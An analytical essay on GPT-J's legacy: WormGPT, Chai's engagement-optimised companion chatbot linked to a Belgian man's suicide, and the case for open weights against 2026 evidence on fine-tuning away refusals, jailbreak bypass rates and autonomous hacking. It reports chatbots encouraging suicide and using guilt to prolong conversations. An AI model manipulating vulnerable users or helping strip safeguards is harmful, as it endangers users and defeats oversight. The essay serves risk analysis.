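Only the WormGPT name connects either product to GPT-J. By 2025 a developer had little reason to choose GPT-J, since much better open-weight models were available. Even in July 2023, Morais could have used GPT-NeoX-20B, one of the smaller versions of BLOOM, or Dolly 2.0, which already followed instructions. Without GPT-J, he would probably have built the same service on another model.

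### How much such tools help criminals

The public evidence about WormGPT and its successors consists of advertisements, user numbers from the sellers and short tests by security companies. Unit 42 asked the two newer tools for parts of an attack and got ransom notes, a fraudulent email and several short programs. It calls the programs functional but describes some as rudimentary and says one does nothing very new. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using malicious models, but it does not identify a victim or trace an attack to either tool. SlashNext and Krebs did not identify a victim or trace an attack to the original WormGPT either.

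These tests show what the tools can write. To find out whether the tools help criminals, researchers would need to compare them with the alternatives. SlashNext, for instance, could have run a drill in which it sent a client's staff its invoice email, one from ChatGPT and one by an experienced scammer, then counted how many people fell for each. Police could learn more from a seized server, which would show what customers asked for and whether they came back.

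WormGPT probably had little advantage over ordinary chatbots for writing fraudulent emails. In the first example in Security Boulevard's reprint, a forum user recommends ChatGPT for making a scam email sound more formal. Fraudulent business emails are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, so a criminal often needs neither a jailbreak nor a special model to have a chatbot correct them. People who write the victim's language badly would benefit most, but they could get the same help from ChatGPT.

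An uncensored model is more useful to people whose requests a commercial chatbot would refuse, or who fear that the company running it will close their accounts. A person who downloads GPT-J avoids both problems. WormGPT's customers avoided them only as long as Morais allowed it, because they rented access to his service and did not have the weights. When the publicity became uncomfortable, he began blocking certain subjects, much as OpenAI does.

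## Chai's companion chatbots and a death in Belgium

Chai Research, a company with a handful of employees, used GPT-J in a legal consumer app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In early 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with one of these characters, and his widow blamed the chatbot.

### A chatbot trained on novels

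Chai opened its platform in May 2022. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) explains that users choose a name, a picture and keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent" to create a character that other users can then talk to. All the characters ran on the same model, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature. By June 2023 the platform typically hosted two million conversations a day.

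The company published its methods in March 2023 in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) write that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland, while fine-tuning on novels and screenplays made them more captivating. They then trained a much smaller model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would hold a user's interest.

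Developers often pay people to compare replies for this purpose, but Chai used its customers' behaviour instead. In the main version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with six replies, the first four counted as good and the last two as bad. The app also has a button for requesting a different reply, and a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button. Chai Research reports on its blog that it served over 70 million replies a day and that users asked for a replacement about 20% of the time. At that rate, this button alone produced about 14 million labels a day.

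Each time a user sent a message, GPT-J wrote four possible replies. The reward model gave each of them a score:

R(reply) = P(the reply is engaging, given the recent conversation)

The app showed the user only the reply with the highest score. The reward model was usually the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and read the last 256 tokens of the conversation. Choosing from sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14% but took four times as much computation. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% when the researchers added a second of delay.

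### What the selection did to conversations

To test the system, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to different versions of the chatbot and followed them for 30 days. One group received GPT-J's replies without any selection. The table compares the other groups with this one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
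| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept 13. The version that produced the longest conversations had the lowest retention of the three after a month. Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" and uses conversation length mainly as a quicker substitute.

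The paper's summary gives a larger figure for conversation length, an increase of up to 70%. Results varied widely between tests, partly because the tests used different amounts of data. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the increase, while making the model ten times as large added only 5. A popular app could therefore improve its chatbot just by recording more conversations. The paper looks unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results, but random assignment and large groups make it good evidence that the selection increased use of the app.

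It is much weaker evidence that users benefited. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back. But people may also stay because they are lonely or feel unable to leave, and the labels don't distinguish these reasons from enjoyment. They also penalise some replies that a responsible person would give. If a chatbot advised a distressed user to close the app and call a friend, and the user did, the labels would train the reward model to score that reply as bad.

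Later research supports this concern. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six companion apps, including Chai. An OpenAI model played the user, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the chatbot tried to prolong the conversation with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. This figure is for all six apps combined, so the rate for Chai alone could differ. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. The same replies made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that looks only at conversation length could wrongly conclude that its users are satisfied.

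Irvine and colleagues also excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from their average, because a few very long ones made it unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of the platform's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500. The exclusion makes statistical sense, but it left the heaviest users out of the company's quick measure of success.

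### The conversations with "Eliza"

The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the man's death on 28 March 2023, after interviewing his widow and reading the conversations. The newspaper changed the couple's names. He was in his thirties, had two young children, and had become increasingly anxious about climate change. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, he found refuge in talking to a chatbot called Eliza. His widow compared the chatbot to a drug he could not do without, morning or night.

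His widow discovered the conversations after his death. *La Libre* found that Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. It told him that he loved it more than his wife and that he and it would live together in heaven. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. When he shared suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) goes further, citing the widow and the chat logs to report that the chatbot encouraged him.

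The claim that the conversations caused his death rests on the account of his widow, who told *La Libre*, "If it wasn't for Eliza, he would still be here." The psychiatrist who had treated him agreed. But his widow had also been worried about his mental state before the intense conversations began, and nobody can know what would have happened without them. Newspapers published only extracts, so outsiders cannot judge the whole exchange. The extracts do show that the chatbot responded dangerously to a vulnerable person, whatever its part in his death.

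Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, interviewed Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI specialist at Vlerick Business School who had read the exchanges and put the widow in touch with the newspaper. De Ketelaere said the chatbot should have stopped or warned the man as soon as he mentioned suicide, but had carried on as if nothing had happened. De Ketelaere also suspected that people were toying with him through the chatbot, partly because it used exclamations such as "Oh, God no…". The exclamations are poor evidence of human involvement, because a model fine-tuned on novels and screenplays would write like that on its own.

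### What Chai changed

Chai added a message for users who mention suicide. The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* quotes the wording the company gave *La Libre*: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help." William Beauchamp, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death.

Even with the warning message in place, Vice found that the app could still produce very harmful content about suicide if a user explicitly asked for it. Chai had added this basic warning quickly, which shows that it was not difficult to build. The company could have included it when it opened the platform, since some of its millions of users were bound to bring up suicide.

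Three months later, Lu and colleagues set out the company's approach to safety without mentioning the case. Chai tested each new character on thousands of recorded conversations, they wrote, and rejected it if an automatic classifier judged its replies unsafe. To measure progress, they counted how many of the words in each day's conversations appeared in a dictionary of terms related to hate, self-harm, sex and violence:

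unsafe share = words found in the dictionary ÷ all words

This share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and the researchers concluded that the model was safe to deploy. The measure cannot support that conclusion, because a promise to live together in heaven could contain none of the dictionary's words, while a useful reply about suicide prevention would probably contain some. Two of the three updates also came before the Belgian man's conversations and did not prevent Eliza's replies to him.

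### EleutherAI's part and Chai's part

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, said it was "essential to clearly define responsibilities", according to The Brussels Times. The newspaper first attributed the chatbot's technology to OpenAI and corrected the mistake the next day.

GPT-J's licence allowed commercial use. When the man died, the model card did not yet include warnings against unmoderated use and direct interaction with the public, though EleutherAI had recommended that a person check or filter the output. EleutherAI added the warnings on 29 March 2023, the day after *La Libre*'s report. The timing suggests a connection, but EleutherAI did not mention the case in its description of the edit.

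Chai could not have followed that advice by having people check every reply, because 70 million replies a day, at ten seconds each, would have required more than 24,000 people working eight-hour days. It would have had to use automatic filters or restrict what its characters could discuss. The new wording might not have stopped the company either. EleutherAI now warns against deployment without "fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", and Chai had already fine-tuned the model. The warning against human-facing use is stricter, but the licence did not make it binding.

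Chai made the decisions most directly connected to the harm. It chose to reward replies that kept people talking, offered characters that professed love, and opened the app to the public without an adequate response to suicidal users. Its co-founder Thomas Rialan accepted this, telling Vice, "It wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for this tragic story". He said that Chai's own work had made the model more emotional, fun and engaging. The statement is credible because a company has little reason to take blame away from a supplier. But nobody has published which version of the chatbot the man used, so the statement does not prove that the system described in Chai's paper produced the replies.

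In the interview with Lovens, De Ketelaere also put some of the blame on open release, objecting that anyone could copy an open-source model and add any data to it. De Ketelaere compared launching chatbots without testing them on users to selling a medicine without testing it for side effects. The comparison applies more directly to Chai than to EleutherAI, because Chai knew what its product was for and could have tested it with the people likely to use it. EleutherAI could have tested GPT-J for dangerous replies before releasing it, but could not have tested the characters and reward model that Chai added afterwards.

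### Would an API provider have prevented it?

Open weights let Chai operate without permission from OpenAI, which might have refused it as a customer or demanded better safeguards. The engagement system did not depend on open weights, because a company can generate four replies through an API and choose one with its own reward model. The provider's rules would have helped only if the provider had understood what Chai was doing and been willing to intervene.

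Chai's position toward its users was much like an API provider's. Users did not have the weights, and every conversation passed through Chai's servers, where the company recorded it. Chai could add a warning, change the model or close an account at any time. The later cases involving closed models are therefore a fair test of how well a company uses that kind of control.

In 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, a companion service that ran on its own closed models. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Dupré (2026) reports that Setzer's mother sued the company that October, alleging the platform had caused his death. Shortly afterwards, Futurism's reporters found many characters on the service devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a reporter from contacting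 a helpline. The company allowed users as young as 13 and had claimed the platform was safe for them.

The family of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who died in 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations and already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before his death.

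The dispute over causation resembles the Belgian one because both people were already at risk, but it is easier to establish who had control. OpenAI held the weights, had a system that recognised dangerous messages, and could have ended the conversation, but it continued.

More lawsuits followed in 2026. In one, described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October, eight US states sued OpenAI within a day of five private complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent. The alleged goal is the same one that Chai had openly measured and optimised.

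The cases show that an API provider could not be relied on to stop conversations like the Belgian man's, but they do not show that closed models are as dangerous as open ones. ChatGPT has far more users than Chai, so we would expect more deaths among its users even if it were safer per person, and nobody has published comparable rates. A large provider can also improve its safeguards for all its users at once, while EleutherAI could not change the copy of GPT-J on Chai's servers.

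App stores can remove a companion app whatever model it uses. Chai AI (2026) announced in July that its app was going through Apple's review process, and reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million. In November Apple removed Talkie, a competitor with 11 million monthly users, from its store worldwide. Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, reports that the removal followed allegations that Talkie's characters had sent sexual messages to children.

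## EleutherAI's argument for releasing the weights, premise by premise

EleutherAI decided to publish models like GPT-J before anyone had fine-tuned one for crime or companionship. EleutherAI explained the decision in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*. It described AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on, perhaps the most important, and was "by now quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would be good for society on balance. The argument makes four claims:

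- Some important safety research is possible only with the weights of a large model.
- Models of GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous, so researchers can study them while it is still safe to do so.
- OpenAI did almost all the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because well-funded organisations can copy the model from the description.
- Withholding language models does not protect society from disinformation.

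EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters" (about 5,700 times GPT-3's count), because nobody could know what such a system might do.

### Research that needs the weights

The claim about research has held up best. Causal tracing and ROME, for example, required researchers to read and change GPT-J's activations and weights, which no API allows.

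In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues thought that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society might work much like GPT. If so, experiments on existing language models could help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They suggested looking inside models for deceptive processes before they cause harm, using a model's knowledge of human values to judge another system's behaviour, and having models write out their reasoning. They warned that this written reasoning might have little to do with how the model reaches its decisions.

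GPT-2's weights were already public, and Meng and colleagues used them for most of their work on ROME. But Black and colleagues argued that some abilities appear only in larger models, and that researchers cannot learn much about powerful AI from "models which can barely form coherent sentences". The Toolformer experiments support their argument, since the smaller versions of GPT-2 gained almost nothing from most tools.

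A harder problem is that the same weights help people who want to make AI more capable. Black and colleagues accepted this risk but expected it to be small, because the leading laboratories already had better models and the most useful lesson, that making language models larger works, was already public. Cottier later also estimated that the open models hardly helped these laboratories.

However, this reply conflicts with the case for release. Black and colleagues also wrote that many research questions require models "as close to the cutting edge as possible". The closer an open model is to the frontier, the more useful it is to safety researchers, but the less its developer can rely on everyone else already having something better. EleutherAI did not face this choice because it lacked the hardware to train a model near the frontier.

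A developer could instead give the weights only to approved researchers, as Meta did with OPT-175B. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's next model, LLaMA, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Meta meant LLaMA's weights for approved researchers, but they soon spread further. Approval also tends to favour established institutions, whereas EleutherAI wanted to help researchers with few resources.

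### What GPT-3's record could prove

EleutherAI argued that GPT-3 had existed for a year without a malicious AI taking over the world, so models of that scale were not "world-endingly dangerous". This was weak evidence about an open model, because GPT-3 had spent the year on OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and withdraw access, and outsiders had little chance to fine-tune it.

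Since 2021, people have fine-tuned GPT-J, edited facts it had learned, connected it to tools and sold services built on it. The most serious harm linked to it is the Belgian man's death, in which the chatbot's role is disputed, and nothing has come close to a global catastrophe. EleutherAI was therefore right about the risk of catastrophe, though it did not claim that the model was harmless in other ways.

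EleutherAI gave the limit of a quadrillion parameters only as an example, but such a line is hard to draw by size. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed a model with more than seven times as many parameters, so a rule based on parameter count could allow a dangerous small model or forbid a harmless large one. EleutherAI also did not say what it would do with a model between GPT-3's size and a quadrillion parameters.

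### Who could copy GPT-3

EleutherAI attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 to the publication of the GPT-3 paper. "The only secret was that it was possible," it wrote. It noted that OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best, and listed six other large models, including Google's Switch Transformer and Huawei's PanGu-α. Two of the six, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3, so they show that other companies were building large models, but not that those companies had copied OpenAI's.

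EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the damage from such technology. The post offers no data for either percentage. EleutherAI argued that nobody could keep the technology from these actors, so the best policy was to let everyone else study it.

EleutherAI reasoned that if "random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model with donated computing power, just about anyone could. But the volunteers' model, GPT-J, was 29 times smaller than GPT-3, and renting the chips to train even that would have cost about $220,000 without Google's help. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J by following a guide, and nothing suggests that he or WormGPT's seller could have trained a comparable model from scratch.

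EleutherAI could reply that, as its guess predicts, such people did little damage compared with what a hostile government could do. That reply works for GPT-J, which gave criminals little they could not get elsewhere, but not for a model that supplies a skill its users lack. If a model can break into computer systems by itself, an ordinary criminal who downloads it may join the most dangerous 1%.

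Google supplied the computing power for GPT-J, which also complicates the claim that withholding is futile. The company gave no reasons for its support. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who had just helped to found its competitor Anthropic, asked in his newsletter whether Google's official policy was that such models should spread across the open internet, and who at the company had approved the project. Clark did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments, and did not say which he rejected, but he wrote that "it feels good that these arguments are legible".

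If volunteers needed a large company's help to train GPT-J, the company could have delayed them by refusing. One refusal might not have been enough, since CoreWeave had also promised EleutherAI GPUs. But few organisations could make such an offer, so limiting the spread of these models was more feasible than EleutherAI suggested.

### Disinformation and "Photoshop for text"

EleutherAI argued that language models were only the latest tool for spreading falsehoods, and that troll farms and social media algorithms were more serious threats. It accused companies of "security theatre" for putting their models behind a paid API and presenting this as a contribution to safety. It also compared language models to Photoshop. Society had not banned Photoshop or stopped people from studying image manipulation, and EleutherAI thought researchers likewise needed language models to develop countermeasures.

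Even a temporary delay can be useful. Both Zelikman and Howard had valued the few months' warning that OpenAI gave by withholding GPT-2. Countermeasures have also been slow to arrive. In a 2023 statement to the US Senate forum on AI, Biderman wrote that nobody knew how to detect machine-generated text or images reliably. Biderman partly blamed closed models and tools, because researchers could not test the products companies were selling as detectors.

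The comparison with Photoshop has also become less convincing for images. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but open image models made this much easier for people without any skill. Users can fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular person and share it. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerably to the risk and had already harmed real people. They did not find comparable evidence for text models.

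Biderman also argues in the statement that closed models are not safe, that "their dangers are just hidden", and that commercial safety filters are better at making models look safe than at making them safe. Nasr and colleagues supported this a month later, when they got ChatGPT to reveal training data by asking it to repeat a word. But a filter that sometimes fails may still prevent some harm, and the developer can improve it.

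Biderman also argued that a model's developer cannot know in advance what is acceptable in every setting, so the developer should give full information to the people who deploy it. This is sensible, but Chai's case shows that a well-informed company may still neglect its users' safety.

### Leahy and the question of precedent

In 2019, two years before GPT-J, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy decided not to release a copy of GPT-2 that he had made in about two weeks, without much experience in the field. He had at first meant to publish it, but people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, persuaded him that this would set a bad precedent.

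His copy was worse than the original on many measures, so publishing it would have done little direct harm. But the argument from precedent applies even when a model isn't dangerous, because people who ignore a developer's request for caution whenever they can may keep doing so when the request concerns something worse. The same argument applied to GPT-J. EleutherAI did not answer it directly in 2021, though its promise to withhold a model of unprecedented size was a partial answer.

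Leahy co-wrote the 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B paper, which defends that model's release but adds that the argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". It asks anyone with a powerful model to think carefully about what to release, how and when. The paper defends releasing one model that trailed the frontier and does not support open weights in general. Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, a company that works on alignment.

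### Marginal risk

The argument about copying and the argument about disinformation both compare a release with what people could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues turned this comparison into a method. They define the marginal risk of an open model as the amount by which it increases harm from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An assessment has six steps:

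1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete, though they stressed that this did not prove the studies wrong. Some of the studies showed, for instance, that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but did not check whether the same information was on the internet. The evidence on WormGPT is incomplete in the same way, because nobody compared its emails with ChatGPT's.

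They also worked through two cases. They found a large marginal risk from the fake sexual images. For the automatic detection of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low in 2024 because attackers already had programs for this, they found no evidence of anyone using an open model successfully, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. This judgement assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that AI would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

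Two of the 25 authors, including Biderman, worked at EleutherAI, and several others worked for organisations that publish or host open models. Still, the method does not always favour release, as the example of sexual images shows. The authors acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of risk and gives no way to weigh harm against benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model.

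Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes some kind of attack 5% easier than the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after 15 releases the attack is about twice as easy:

1.05^15 ≈ 2.1

The problem comes from moving the baseline after every release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), therefore recommends considering absolute risk as well, so that a series of modest releases does not reach a dangerous level unnoticed. A developer could set a fixed level of ability above which it will not release a model's weights, whatever its competitors have done.

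*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises the related problem that a comparison made on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model will eventually enable, because people may add to its abilities later. They did this to GPT-J with Toolformer and Dolly.

### How far behind open models were in 2026

EleutherAI's argument relied on its models being far behind the frontier. GPT-J never matched the full GPT-3, and Meta took two years after GPT-3's release to publish a model of the same size. By 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

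Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well and counted the days since the closed model's release. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

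Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months from January 2026 onward, using its own index. It also tracks cybersecurity ability separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own hacking tests. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

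| Estimate | Ability measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, averaged since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

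Part of the difference comes from when the count stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by December because another 29 days had passed. An average over several months will also differ from a count for one newly released model.

The measured gap also depends on the tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short exercises in particular skills as a closed model released four months earlier. The gap was almost seven months on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. It considered the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it had used fewer ranges than short exercises.

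Open models don't always lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also assessed GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It found the model's general abilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber abilities similar to those of one from February 2026.

All these estimates measure the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, not how much better the newest closed models are. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match them. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had done about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.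 No open-weight model had reached that level before, but AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. The estimates also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true gap is probably wider.

### Does the argument still work?

The research case for releasing weights is as good as it was in 2021. AISI, which has no commercial interest in open weights, lists safety research among their benefits and uses open-weight models in some of its own work. Researchers can also now study models close to the frontier, as Black and colleagues wanted.

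GPT-3's record is no longer enough to support the claim that such models are not catastrophically dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with open models, so the comparison needs outside confirmation.

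However, there is independent evidence for the hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment with the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out how to attack browsers that had not yet been updated. It produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim only had to click once.

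EleutherAI was right that other developers soon copy an advance. Zhipu's model appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But those months were useful because Anthropic had given its model only to selected organisations, which, according to Fasano and colleagues, used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model at the same time. Delaying release would have achieved little with GPT-3, but it can give defenders a head start when the model can find security flaws.

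The argument that open weights help defenders has also become more concrete. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both may be right about different victims, since few hospitals have engineers as skilled as Hugging Face's.

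EleutherAI's limit ruled out publishing a model of unprecedented size because nobody could know what it might do. That limit would not have stopped any of these releases. The open models of 2026 follow closed models with similar abilities, so developers have a fair idea of what the open models can do, and some of those abilities are dangerous. A developer now needs a limit based on what the model can do, including after fine-tuning.

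### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to apply such a limit in August 2025, when it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They were simulating an attacker with skilled staff and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

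They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for certain answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests cut refusals to almost zero without reducing its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests, did worse on the other three, and was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On those, the model averaged about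 the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1.

The hacking version hardly improved on the original. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its main problems were general ones such as wasting time and giving up too early. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and neither model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints.

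According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish. Such tests are a far better basis for release than the observation that GPT-3 had not destroyed the world. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model, partly because their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and because they gave the model only simple tools.

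Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Even so, they concluded that it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. Small additions like this can accumulate. The test also becomes outdated as methods improve, while the weights remain available. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

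### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If attackers can undo safety training, a developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford tested this approach. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, slightly larger than GPT-J, on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it.

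To filter hundreds of millions of documents, they first had a language model list key terms from papers on dangerous biology. A simple program searched every document for these terms and passed more than 90% without further checks. The strictest filter removed the rest, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents added in the last stage of training and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

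O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about facts useful for biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where guessing should give 25%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model did not see the options together. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this version and did no worse than the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

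They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models had still learned little of the material after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This is strong evidence that filtering would stop a casual attacker, but weaker evidence that it would stop a well-funded one, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, far less than the budget OpenAI had assumed.

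Filtering did not help when the researchers put the information in the prompt. Given a summary of a scientific paper, the filtered models could answer questions about it as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper may not need the model much. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to look up.

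OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without the halving. Reducing the amount of text may not be enough. OpenAI's tests also depended more on reasoning about experiments, which a model can learn from harmless science.

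O'Brien and colleagues think developers could apply their method to other subjects. But hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.
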